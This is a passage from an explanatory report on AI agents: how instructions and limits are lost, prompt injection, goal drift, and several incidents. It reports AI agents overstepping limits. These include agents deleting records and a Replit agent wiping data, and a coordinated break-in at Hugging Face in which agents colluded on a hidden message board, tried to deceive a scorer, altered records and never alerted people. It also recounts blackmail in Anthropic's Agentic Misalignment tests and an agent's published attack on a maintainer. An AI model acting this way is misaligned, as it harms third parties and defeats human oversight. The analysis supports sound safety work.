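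The person in the failing-tests example would have been in a worse position. They asked the agent to investigate because they didn't know why the tests were failing. A rule about database passwords would have been useful at step 4, but nobody had reason to think of databases until the agent had changed the code and one test still failed. Someone who can list every limit a task needs has often already done much of the investigation.

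General rules avoid some of this. After the gym case, TechRadar's *I thought asking an AI agent to book a gym class* proposed a standing instruction that forbids an agent to bypass restrictions or alter another person's booking, and requires it to ask before doing anything irreversible. That would have covered both of the agent's actions at the gym, though it was written with knowledge of them. The agent would also still have to judge when a general rule applies, which the rule was meant to avoid. In the gym case, it would have had to recognise that its "test" was irreversible before running it.

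Written limits can also fail outright. Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, recounts a case reported by Fortune in which an entrepreneur, who had put his key constraints in capital letters, spent days building software with a Replit agent. On the ninth day, the agent deleted 1,206 executive records. A written limit only influences the model, unlike one that a sandbox enforces. AISI drew that lesson from its own incident and is adding finer network controls because it holds that containment should not depend on the model's choices.

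Detailed instructions also have drawbacks. The biologists whom Passi and Singh observed argued over how much of the scientific method to put in the prompt. A minimal prompt gave the agent the goal, the data and the desired output. A maximal one added intermediate steps, file conventions and ready-made helper code. One researcher worried that the maximal prompt would "smuggle a solution", so that the agent would merely assemble work the scientists had already done. In a small trial, the agent did slightly worse with the minimal prompt, but the maximal one used more tokens and so cost more to run. The bigger drawback is the time it takes to write out every important detail, which can cancel the benefit of delegating.

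A tight limit can also rule out good work. If the person had told the agent to edit only the file named in the error message, the agent could not have updated the twelve other files that use the library.

### Specification error or disposition

Many people regard these incidents as ordinary specification errors. In a notice about the gym case, the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber security agency, lists ambiguous instructions and poorly enforced boundaries among the causes of unsafe agent behaviour. It also advises people to keep agents to low-risk tasks (ASD, 2026). Bruce Schneier, a security expert, told Anadolu that agents are like a genie who grants a wish to the letter, and that they act without malice on the understanding they have. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, also told Anadolu that not every such incident is evidence of "rogue AI" and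 that AI companies gain from hype about their products. In *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, Newport blames systems that automatically execute a language model's plans, because training is too crude to give the model a full sense of human norms.

The rival view is that the models have a disposition to put the goal before the limits on it. "Disposition" here means that certain outputs are more probable in certain situations, and implies nothing about what a model wants. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) found the same pattern across dozens of breaches, in which people set the objective and the agents kept looking for another way through when they met a barrier. OpenAI gave a similar account of how its models behaved in the July attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, and METR has caught models cheating in its own tests.

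If incomplete instructions fully explained the behaviour, completing them should end it. Doing so nearly ended it in the sales setting but not in the coding settings, and reinforcement learning had also raised the rate of gaming in tasks whose wording stayed the same. Astra's habit of asking for permission and then proceeding without it is even harder to attribute to ambiguity, since the model had identified the limit in its own request. The gym case, where the user stated no limit, fits the first view better. AISI's incident supports both views, because the prompt was incomplete but a person of ordinary judgement would not have read it as permission to deceive strangers.

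The disposition also seems to depend on whether the agent has an acceptable way to fail. AISI's misconfigured prompts removed that option by making the task look impossible within its bounds. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues instead told models that they could skip a task they couldn't solve. In the setting with the missing article, the rate of invented summaries fell below 3% for every model except Grok 4, where it fell to 7%. The same offer did less in the coding settings, where for some models it made no difference or slightly raised the rate. Still, it is easy to add to an instruction, and the person doesn't have to foresee the obstacle. "If you can't fix a test, tell me why" would have given the agent at step 4 a way to finish without the password.

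## New inputs during a run

In the failing-tests example, the changed library, the database and the password all entered the context after the instruction, and each changed what the agent did next. Agents are useful largely because they can respond to such discoveries. But it also means that strangers and computer programs write much of the text that influences an agent during a long run, and the person who started the run may never read it.

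### What enters the context

| New input | Who wrote it | Does the person running the agent see it first? |
|---|---|---|
| Tool results and errors | Usually a program | Rarely |
| Retrieved documents | Their authors, often strangers writing for human readers | Only if they chose the document |
| Messages from third parties | Anyone who can reach the agent, including other agents | Not if the agent reads its own inbox |
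| Saved memory | Usually the agent itself, in an earlier session | Only if they inspect the stored notes |
| Timers and events | The harness, another program, or the agent that set the reminder | Usually not |

These kinds of input overlap. A web page that an agent fetches with a tool is also a tool result, and a program's log can contain a sentence that a customer typed into a form. An agent therefore can't reliably use the tool that supplied a piece of text to tell who wrote it.

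Saved memory lets one session affect another. According to Zhou and colleagues, memory stores hold the user's preferences, records of earlier runs, resolved ambiguities, and facts about the field. The harness retrieves items that seem relevant, and these can influence which procedure the agent follows. The record of that procedure may also become memory, so one mistaken note can contribute to another. A note can also remain after the permission it records has ended. For this reason, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a review of agents that act on software and machines, distinguishes memory from lasting authority. If the agent in the example had saved "database login approved" in March, the note would show that someone once approved a login, but not that the approval still holds.

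An event-triggered agent starts work when something happens, such as an email arriving, without anyone typing a request. The team in the example could connect its agent to the nightly tests so that a failure at 3 a.m. would start it. The standing instruction might be months old, and nobody would have seen that night's error before the agent acted on it. OpenClaw, the harness in the gym case, supports this. The programmer Heinemeier Hansson describes giving an OpenClaw agent its own machine, long-term memory and reminders, so that it can check its email and notifications continually. He isolated his agent from his personal data, but writes that other people give theirs access to everything on their computers.

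### Information and authority

Some inputs only give the agent information. The log in the example is evidence that a library has changed, and the agent can weigh it against other evidence. Other inputs are presented as having the authority to settle what the agent should or may do.

An agent can't tell from a sentence's grammar whether to act on it. A project's installation guide is full of commands, and an agent that needs to install the project should usually follow them, because the person's request covers doing so. "The owner has approved the database login" contains no command, but it is a claim of permission. Whether the agent should accept it depends on who wrote it and whether the writer could grant that permission, and the agent can't determine either from the sentence alone.

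The model receives the user's instructions and tool results as tokens in one sequence. The harness marks where the system prompt, the user's message and each tool result begin, but the markers are tokens too. A language model's design does not prevent text in a tool result from influencing its output the way a user's request would. Any difference in their influence has to come from training.

An instruction hierarchy is an attempt to train a model to treat instructions differently depending on their source. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed one in 2024 that ranks the developer's system prompt first, the user's messages second and anything a tool returns last. They trained a model on examples of both agreement and conflict, teaching it to follow lower-ranking instructions that fitted the higher ones and ignore any that conflicted with them. The ranking of roles in Codex follows the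 same idea.

Models vary widely in how well they keep to the ranking. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) put models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt told them to maximise profit, and a user message straight afterwards told them to minimise carbon emissions instead. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt in all ten runs, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost always followed the user. A developer therefore can't assume that a model will follow the system prompt over the user, though following the user isn't clearly a fault, since a real user may be entitled to change a fund's goal.

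The hierarchy also covers only those who may direct the model. In Zhu and Cai's scheme, the person or institution that delegates a task supplies both the goal and the legitimate authority to pursue it, while other people who bear the consequences are outside the system. A gym, for example, can decide who gets a place in a class even though it can't give orders to a member's agent. For the agent, the gym's rules are information about somebody else's authority, and they have no obvious place in a ranking of system, user and tool messages.

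### Prompt injection

In prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions where an agent will read them, such as on a web page or in an email, so that the agent will follow them. The attack is possible because agents receive information and instructions through the same channel.

Databases once had a similar weakness, in which text that a visitor typed into a form could run as a command. Programmers largely fixed it by sending commands and data to the database separately. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre argued in December 2025 that language models have no equivalent fix, because they don't enforce a boundary between instructions and data within a prompt, and that prompt injection may never be fully preventable. Training can make the model less likely to follow injected instructions, and classifiers can catch some attacks before the model reads them, but neither rules out a successful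 attack.

In Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the success rate of attacks varied widely with the setting. No attack succeeded in a coding environment, even with 200 attempts and Anthropic's additional safeguards switched off. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without those safeguards. With 200 attempts, the attacker succeeded at least once 78.6% of the time without the safeguards and 57.1% of the time with them.

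If the attempts had been independent, a 17.8% chance of success on each would have pushed the cumulative chance past 78.6% by the eighth try. The slower climb suggests that the model was easy to attack in some scenarios and very hard to attack in others. These are one developer's own tests of a model it has since replaced several times, so they are better evidence of the pattern than of today's rates. The pattern matters for agents that work unattended, because someone who can send an agent one email can usually send more.

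The kind of interface may explain some of the gap. Zhu and Cai point out that a structured tool call names an operation and its arguments, so ordinary software can check the request before carrying it out. An agent with a mouse and keyboard can do almost anything on the screen, which means that anyone who redirects the agent can too.

### How an instruction loses force

An instruction can also lose influence over the model without an attacker. The instruction in the failing-tests example is about a dozen tokens long. After a few hours of reading logs and source files, the model's context might hold 120,000 tokens, and the instruction would make up about one ten-thousandth of it.

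The model can still pick out a short passage that matters, so a small share of the context doesn't necessarily mean a weak influence. Summarisation is a more direct threat because it can remove the passage. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, asked an OpenClaw agent to look through her email and suggest what to delete, but to do nothing until she approved. It began deleting messages anyway. The same arrangement had worked on a small test inbox. She said her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and that the summary left out the instruction to wait.

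Limits of this kind are probably lost more often than goals when an agent's history is summarized. A summary written to help the agent continue tends to record the aim, the progress so far and the next step. Obeying "Don't delete anything yet" produces no action for the summary to record. The summary in Yue's case would have looked complete to anyone who didn't remember what she had asked for.

### Goal drift

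An agent can also move away from its instruction while the full text is still in the context. Researchers call this goal drift. Arike, Donoway and colleagues designed the main experiment on it in *Technical Report* (2025), and Menon and colleagues later reused the simulated fund from that experiment.

The system prompt gave the agent a goal, such as minimising the emissions of the companies the fund invested in. At each step, representing three months, the agent received new prices and bought or sold shares, some of which served the goal and others a competing one, such as profit. It also read news of more successful rivals and emails from dissatisfied clients and staff. None of these messages contained an instruction to change the goal, so in the terms above they were information rather than claims of authority.

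Let φ be the fraction of the available budget that the agent invested in line with its goal. The drift score compares a run under pressure with a baseline run without it:

drift = φ(baseline) − φ(run), or 0 if that is negative

An agent scores 0.2 if it invests 80% of its budget in line with the goal when left alone and 60% under pressure. The researchers averaged the scores over 20 runs.

All four models drifted when the prompt simply stated the goal. Drift scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was low emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 when it was profit. In the profit version, the two more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted furthest, with scores above 0.9. Messages that appealed to the model's training caused the most drift. For example, an email explaining how the agent could help pension funds by changing course had more effect than a blunt demand. Reminding the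 models that the stated goal was their "one and only goal" reduced drift significantly in every case.

The reminder had less effect in a second set-up, where the agent had to pursue profit temporarily as a means to its real goal of cutting emissions, then switch back. All the models drifted more the longer the profit phase lasted. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs, and after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens it had only a slight tendency to keep shares it should have sold. The other models also failed more often by keeping the wrong shares than by buying them. A reviewer could easily miss this kind of drift, because the error is a sale that never appears in the record.

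Arike and colleagues tested why the drift happened. When they replaced the first phase with a single token repeated to the same length, drift mostly fell well below its earlier level, so distance from the instruction was not the main cause, at least at these lengths. They then kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies with meaningless strings, and drift rose with the number of such replies. The agent seemed to continue the pattern of its earlier behaviour, much as planted errors made further errors more likely in the addition experiment by Sinha and colleagues. Most of the supporting correlations weren't statistically significant, and the researchers call this evidence only suggestive.

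By 2026, the original pressure caused almost no drift in any of the newer models that Menon and colleagues tested, running each one ten times for 30 steps. They then gave the same models the context of a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, and let them continue it for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift and usually made it worse. Models that reasoned before acting resisted better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal. All the models continued the same GPT-4o mini run, so a different run might give different results. The researchers also tried a hospital setting, where agents ranked emergency patients, and concluded that the effect depends heavily on the environment.

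Some of the remaining drift may come from ambiguous wording. Agents often put new money into the right shares but kept the wrong ones they had inherited. Explicitly stating that the budget included existing holdings led GPT-5-mini to follow the goal consistently, but made little difference to most of the other models.

In another test, Menon and colleagues let a model pursue profit for 15 steps and then rewrote the system prompt to make low emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while Sonnet with reasoning switched on moved to the new goal. This matters to anyone who corrects an agent during a run, because on some models the agent's earlier actions outweigh the new instruction. Obedience to the instruction hierarchy didn't predict the results, since Qwen3-235B came third in the test of contradictory instructions but was among the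 models most prone to drift.

### The Agentic Misalignment experiment

The messages in the investment studies put pressure on the model gradually and repeatedly. In *Agentic Misalignment*, which Anthropic published in June 2025, a single discovery was enough to change a model's behavior. The researchers gave the model control of a fictional company's email and a goal of promoting American industry. While reading the messages, it learned that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon with a model that had a different goal, and that the same executive was having an affair.

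Nobody asked the model to act on either fact. In the main version, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used the affair to blackmail the executive in 96% of runs. GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta did so in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. The researchers tested 16 models from several companies, and in other scenarios some leaked confidential documents to a competitor or let an executive die. When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals, the harmful behaviour largely disappeared. Instructions forbidding such behaviour reduced it but didn't end it.

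Many people object that the scenarios were contrived. The model had few harmless ways to protect its goal, and the emails presented the threat alongside material it could use for blackmail. The researchers concede that this may have suggested to the model that it was supposed to use the material. They also said they knew of no case of the behaviour in real use.

Their own data strengthen the objection. When they asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test, it blackmailed the executive in 6.5% of the runs where it wrote that it was in a test and 55.1% of those where it wrote that the situation was real. The model may behave worse when it believes the consequences are real, or it may be playing along with a story it finds convincing. Either way, the 96% figure does not estimate how often a deployed agent would blackmail someone. The experiment does show that information alone,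 without an instruction, can lead a model from ordinary office work to serious harm.

In May 2026, Anthropic reported in *Teaching Claude why* that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 had blackmailed anyone in this test. By then the scenario was famous, and the company had trained its models with this kind of failure in mind. Newer models are also better at recognising tests. The result is encouraging for this scenario, but it is weaker evidence of how models would act on discoveries that nobody has thought to test.

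### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* describes the incident in four blog posts, the last of which includes a statement from the agent's anonymous operator. The agent also wrote its own account of the incident.

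The operator told the agent to work independently on open-source scientific software, looking for bugs and submitting fixes. The operator also told it to set its own reminders to check mentions and respond to comments, and to blog often so that the operator could read the blog instead of receiving messages. Shambaugh quotes the operator as saying that when the agent reported a comment on its work, they usually replied "you respond, dont ask me".

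OpenClaw also keeps a file called SOUL.md, which describes the agent's personality and enters the context at the start of each session. This agent's version included "Don't stand down", "Call things out", and a rule against being an asshole. The agent could edit the file, and Shambaugh notes that OpenClaw's default text invites it to. The operator couldn't say when "Don't stand down" had appeared. A person may have written that line as an instruction, or the agent may have written it as a memory for itself, and the model would have read it the same way in either case.

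The agent had submitted a change to Matplotlib that, by its own measurement, cut the running time of one operation by 36%. The change responded to an issue labeled "Good first issue" (Willison, 2026). The new input was Shambaugh's refusal. He closed the submission with a comment that the issue was meant for human contributors. Matplotlib requires a person who can show that they understand any new code, and Shambaugh had set this task aside to help beginners learn, spending longer writing it up than the fix would have taken him. The maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile to be worth accepting from anyone.

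Shambaugh's comment did not assert any authority over the agent, but he did have authority over what went into matplotlib. The agent could have moved to another project, or told its operator that this one didn't accept its work. Instead, according to *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), it searched Shambaugh's past contributions and found at least seven similar improvements that the project had accepted. It then published a post accusing him of hypocrisy and linked to it in a comment under the closed submission. In the log, the refusal appears under "Obstacle encountered" and the response under "Counterattack". According to Shambaugh, the agent also looked for personal information about him, guessed at his motives and presented invented details as fact. The agent later apologised.

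In the terms of the previous section, the operator asked for bug fixes, permitted blog posts and replies that nobody would review, and caused the attack. The operator denies having directed the attack or read it before publication. One clause of the published denial reads "I did tell it what to say", but it stands between two denials and has probably lost a "not". Nobody has verified the operator's identity or seen the full record of the agent's messages.

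Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that there was no agent at all. His main evidence is the agent's activity on GitHub, the site that hosts the project. He found that the agent worked continuously for 59 hours and that the attack came eight hours in. This is strong evidence that software was doing the work, but it doesn't rule out a short, well-timed message from the operator. If the personality file is genuine, there is less need to assume such a message to explain the attack. The operator had also been switching the agent between models from several companies. If any switch happened mid-task, the new model continued from a history written by another model, as in Menon and colleagues' experiment.

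The episode then became an input for other AI systems. When Shambaugh asked chatbots to research it, they often stopped partway. He suspected their safety filters, while two readers of his blog blamed strangers who had filled the agent's pages with text meant to make Anthropic's models refuse. The news site Ars Technica published an article that attributed quotations to him that he had never said or written, and later admitted that an AI tool had produced them. He guessed that the tool couldn't open his blog, which blocks such software, and made up quotations instead.

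## Agents that start and instruct other agents

At step 5 of the failing-tests example, the agent starts a second agent to update the twelve other files that use the changed library. The first agent writes the second agent's instruction, and the person may never read it. An agent that divides up work like this and collects the results is called an orchestrator, and each agent it starts is called a subagent.

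### How an agent delegates

The orchestrator picks out part of the task that another agent could do separately. It then makes a tool call containing an instruction, such as "Update these twelve files for the new version of the library". The harness starts a new agent loop with a fresh context, puts the instruction where a user's message would go, and gives the subagent a set of tools. When that loop ends, the harness returns the subagent's final message to the orchestrator as a tool result. The orchestrator combines that message with the results from any other subagents.

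In the notation used earlier, the subagent starts from c(0) = (s′, q′), where the orchestrator wrote q′. This context leaves out the person's own instruction, q, and everything the orchestrator learned in steps 1 to 4, unless the orchestrator copied them in. This is partly an advantage, since the subagent doesn't have to hold hours of logs in its context and several subagents can work at once. But if the person had said to leave one of the twelve files alone, that restriction would reach the subagent only if the orchestrator had repeated it. Information also gets lost when the subagent reports back. A subagent that guessed at one file may report that all twelve are updated, and the orchestrator will see only the report unless it opens the files.

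The subagent's model is trained to follow the user, but here its user is the orchestrator, which is another model. The orchestrator can't legitimately grant permissions it wasn't given. If the person never allowed the database login, the orchestrator can't allow it either, but the subagent can't determine from q′ whether the person did. The harness can help by never giving a subagent access that the orchestrator lacks, although the orchestrator's own access may already be too broad.

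In June 2025, Anthropic described an early product in which a lead agent planned how to research a question and started subagents to search different parts of it in parallel. On Anthropic's own test, Claude Opus 4 leading a team of Claude Sonnet 4 subagents scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone. Such systems also used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of delegating from that of extra computation. An early version started 50 subagents for a simple question. When the lead agent wrote short, vague instructions, subagents misread their tasks or repeated each other's searches, so Anthropic had the lead agent give each subagent an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries.

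In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri and colleagues sorted failures from several multi-agent systems into 14 kinds, in three groups: poor system design, breakdowns between agents, and inadequate checking of the result. The breakdowns between agents included withholding information another agent needed, ignoring another agent's input, and failing to ask for clarification. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the study is more useful for identifying possible failures than for estimating how often they happen now.

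### How limits get lost

Suppose a person gives one instruction with one limit, such as "don't touch the customer records". The orchestrator starts ten subagents, and each of those starts ten more. Every time one agent writes an instruction for another, which is a handoff, the limit survives with probability 0.95. It has to survive two handoffs to reach any one of the 100 final agents:

P(limit arrives) = 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025

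On average, about 10 of the 100 final agents therefore work without the limit. All 100 have it only if all 110 handoffs keep it, which happens in roughly one run in 280 (0.95^110).

An omission at a first handoff removes the limit from ten final agents, rather than the one agent affected by an omission at a second handoff. With ten first handoffs, each with a 5% chance of an omission, the chance of at least one omission is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

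These figures are invented and treat the omissions as independent. In practice, one model writes all ten first instructions from the same context, so if it leaves the limit out of one, it will probably leave it out of others. The average loss stays the same, but more runs would keep the limit throughout, and a few would lose it almost everywhere. A developer who tested the system only a few times could easily miss the problem.

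Limits are probably more likely than goals to be lost when one agent instructs another, just as they are in a summary. The harness could prevent this by copying the person's limits word for word into every subagent's context, however many layers there are, but this would not guarantee that each model follows them.

### Agents that exchange messages as equals

Agents can also exchange messages with none of them in charge. A message from an equal is a new input, which may be useful or wrong, and has no authority over the agent that receives it. A bad instruction from an orchestrator reaches only the agent that receives it and any agents that agent instructs in turn. When agents are equals, a mistake can spread to agents whose own instructions were complete, and an agent may later read its own mistake in another agent's message and take it as confirmation.

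OpenAI combined the two arrangements in its 2026 work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. *Agenții de inteligență artificială nu mai așteaptă instrucțiuni*, an article in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul, reports an account of that work by Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School. According to the article, the agents sent each other about 2.7 million messages and reached a result in 88 hours. That is more than eight messages a second, faster than a person could read them.

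People at OpenAI set the goals, and several groups of agents worked in parallel. Agents within a group shared information on their own. Codex passed the best ideas from group to group, so a model decided which ideas deserved more attention, as the head of a research team might. The account is second-hand and gives no detail on who decided when the work was finished.

Mollick also tried delegation on a small scale, asking Codex to suggest topics for his next post, evaluate them and choose one. It brought in three agents. When he outlined three teams to generate ideas, do research and act as a test audience, the number rose to 13 and the agents organised the rest themselves. He thinks agents coordinate easily because much of management exists to deal with human problems, such as people who protect their territory or withhold information. But he warns that problems can still arise between the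 agents and the people directing them, and cites the Hugging Face incident.

### What OpenAI asked for before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. Each task gave an agent a program with a known weakness, which the agent had to use to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

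The main independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that each agent was clearly instructed to use only the specified weakness and warned that any other method would fail. Nobody asked the agents to contact each other or interact with Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

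Many of the tasks were impossible because the specified weakness didn't give access to the flag. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These were 22% of all tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed with each other. An agent with an impossible task and a large budget could spend days looking for another way to pass.

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, and most or all of the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, but intended it to collaborate through an official tool.

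### How separate agents came to communicate

OpenAI ran each agent in its own sandbox, but the agents installed software from a shared internal store that didn't isolate them from each other. On 12 May, during training, an agent that needed a missing protein data file left a note in the store asking others to upload it. Other agents began finding and leaving notes the next day. OpenAI later reviewed the training and found that agents had occasionally learned to collaborate through improvised channels and that training had reinforced this. It thinks the behaviour came from training with the official collaboration tool, where agents earned rewards for working together.

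OpenAI replaced the store on 6 July, after agents had broken into it and caused an outage. Replacing it erased the notes but couldn't remove what the research model had already learned from them.

The tests resumed on 7 July. Late the next day, an agent that called itself PHASEONE10841 concluded that its task was impossible, noticed that other agents were using the same store, and left a message there asking for ideas. Another group of agents had started a message board about five hours earlier, but the board that grew from this message became far more popular. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had posted over a thousand messages. Wijk and colleagues estimate that by 13 July, about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents in the tests had used the board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

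Some of these agents became orchestrators without anyone giving them the role. PHASEONE10841 passed its notes to a newer agent that had the same task and a much larger budget. This successor sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, although nobody at OpenAI had given it any authority over them. Those agents often passed parts of the assignments on. Nine of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random had received work that began with the successor.

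Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. They believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their actions and fail them for cheating, so they didn't submit these flags. OpenAI wasn't running such a scorer. The agents had inferred its existence from the published ExploitGym paper, and each new agent picked up the belief from the others. Hundreds of agents then spent days trying to deceive the imagined scorer, and some tried to alter their records.

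### Why about 700 agents joined

On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face passwords on the public internet and posted them on the board. Early the next morning, it found a way to make Hugging Face's servers release private files. After another agent confirmed the method, hundreds of agents switched to attacking Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours, more than 90% joined the attack.

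The investigators had AI agents read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Each agent could have several reasons.

| Reason in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about or reaching the scorer | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of earlier runs | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
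| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Most of these agents therefore joined without citing an assignment from anyone. The board gave them a shared aim, a method that worked and evidence that others were already using it. One agent recognised that the attack was outside its scope but reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The investigators didn't have time to inspect the classifications closely. OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions, whereas Wijk and colleagues found that about 60% mainly wanted to understand the scorer and about 30% mainly wanted solutions or other agents' records.

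Unlike in the calculation of lost limits, every agent in this incident had received the limit in its own instruction. Many repeated it in their reasoning, but the agents still ignored it, so giving each agent a copy of the limit was not enough.

Agents also persuaded each other to act against their own tasks. The board needed volunteers for experiments that were likely to end a run, and the successor assigned recruiters to find agents with little budget left. One agent reasoned that "We should obey collective" and promised to shut down its own target program, then tried to delay. Another pressed it to keep its promise, arguing that it had little to lose and that the result would help hundreds of others. The first agent concluded that the sacrifice was rational because the result was so valuable to the others, and apparently went ahead. In an earlier experiment, one agent urged another to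 try something that might cause a permanent crash. The volunteer announced the attempt and did not post again.

Agents shared discoveries freely, and the investigators saw no agent pursue only its own task and leave the general work to others. But agents also overwrote each other's files and impersonated each other by accident, so Mollick's view that agents coordinate easily is only partly right here. To prevent conflicts, they invented rules that let an agent veto another's plan. One agent waited about 40 seconds for vetoes to a risky proposal and went ahead when none came. At least 19 agents adopted digital signatures to prove who had written a message. A signature could show that a known agent had approved an action, but no agent on the board had the authority to approve an attack on another company.

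### Agents that held back

Wijk and colleagues found one agent that refused to take part after concluding that another agent was behind some malicious files on Hugging Face. A second agent decided not to shut down or delete Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risk, but it kept using stolen access.

In a third case, an agent that had found a way to send email considered asking a researcher for access to a private dataset. It asked the board for consent, and another agent vetoed the email as social engineering, which means manipulating people to get access. The first agent complied, which shows that an agent can also restrain an equal by sending it a message. The agent that objected appears to be the one that had found the passwords and opened the way into Hugging Face. If so, it treated deceiving a person as off-limits but not breaking into a company's servers.

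A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none did so. Some concluded that reporting wasn't part of their task. Others saw no way to report, and one noted that it had no user to notify. None of them looked for a way. A few instead raised concerns on the message board, which only other agents read. Agents also sometimes asked other agents, rather than a person, for permission.

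### When people noticed

OpenAI staff saw parts of the activity well before the attack. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed forbidden internet access and messages between agents. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the software store as a message board, but on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. After the outage in early July, OpenAI fixed the weakness it had found and restarted the tests. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the messages at the time. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

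During the attack, the agents ran commands on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face and downloaded four private code repositories. A large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July. The investigators don't know why but think some outside process probably ended their runs. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July and disclosed the breach on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible.

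OpenAI's response began with an alert on 19 July about agents attacking its own systems. Some of those agents ran on a different internal model and had used material left by the earlier agents to regain administrator access. The earlier agents' messages remained after their runs ended and were influencing agents that had never taken part in the original conversation.

On 20 July, nine days after the attack began, OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords among the files its agents had saved. It asked Hugging Face to cancel them and learned that Hugging Face had already done so in response to the breach. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this as the moment OpenAI found out it was responsible. Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

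### What the investigators could examine

The three investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. OpenAI gave them nearly all the messages on the main board and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' original reasoning. Tests suggest that this data covers slightly over 90% of the board's activity between 7 and 13 July, which makes the timeline and the large numbers fairly reliable.

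Their access was limited in other ways. OpenAI set the dates, and the investigators agreed with the company in advance on seven questions. These did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or how well the company's safeguards had worked. The investigators couldn't run the research model, so they couldn't test, for example, whether agents with solvable tasks would also have joined. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report before publication. The investigators took no payment, but they acknowledge that wanting companies to keep inviting outsiders in affected some of their decisions about the text.

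GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, read most of the material because people couldn't have read it in the time available. It made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, which could have made the agent's conduct look better than it was. This makes the findings about rare events the least certain. A search that found one refusal could have missed others, as well as agents that meant to deceive people.

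### Ordinary deployments

OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that required impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages that drew other agents off course. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls it a major warning shot. The rate at which agents joined the attack is a poor guide to everyday use, because they had instructions to hack something, reduced safeguards and, in some cases, far larger budgets than OpenAI offers its customers. The 700 attackers were also a small fraction of the tens of thousands of agents in the tests, and those that reached the board mostly had impossible tasks.

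After the incident, OpenAI repeated the ExploitGym tests with the harness and system prompt it uses for Codex. In preliminary results, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure outside their task fell to less than 1% of its earlier level. A reviewing model like the one Codex offers would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs OpenAI tried it on. OpenAI ran these tests itself and already knew what it was looking for. The results suggest that the surrounding software makes a large difference, but they don't show how agents would behave under those safeguards if hundreds of them could find each other again.

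Some of the conditions do occur in ordinary work. In May, one of the first attempts to get around the software store's limits came from an agent with a spreadsheet task that depended on links it couldn't open. Customers' agents also encounter broken links and missing files, and they share storage and code with other agents. The July case was dangerous because it combined such an obstacle with a channel that no person was reading.

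OpenAI was in charge of every agent on the board, so it could shut them all down and search their records once it understood what was happening. Reid and colleagues call this singular governance, where one organisation can act on the whole system. They distinguish it from federated governance, where several organisations share rules, and from open environments such as the public internet, where nobody is in charge. If a company's agent receives a bad suggestion from a stranger's agent, the company can stop only its own agent.

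## How much a person still directs, and how it is measured

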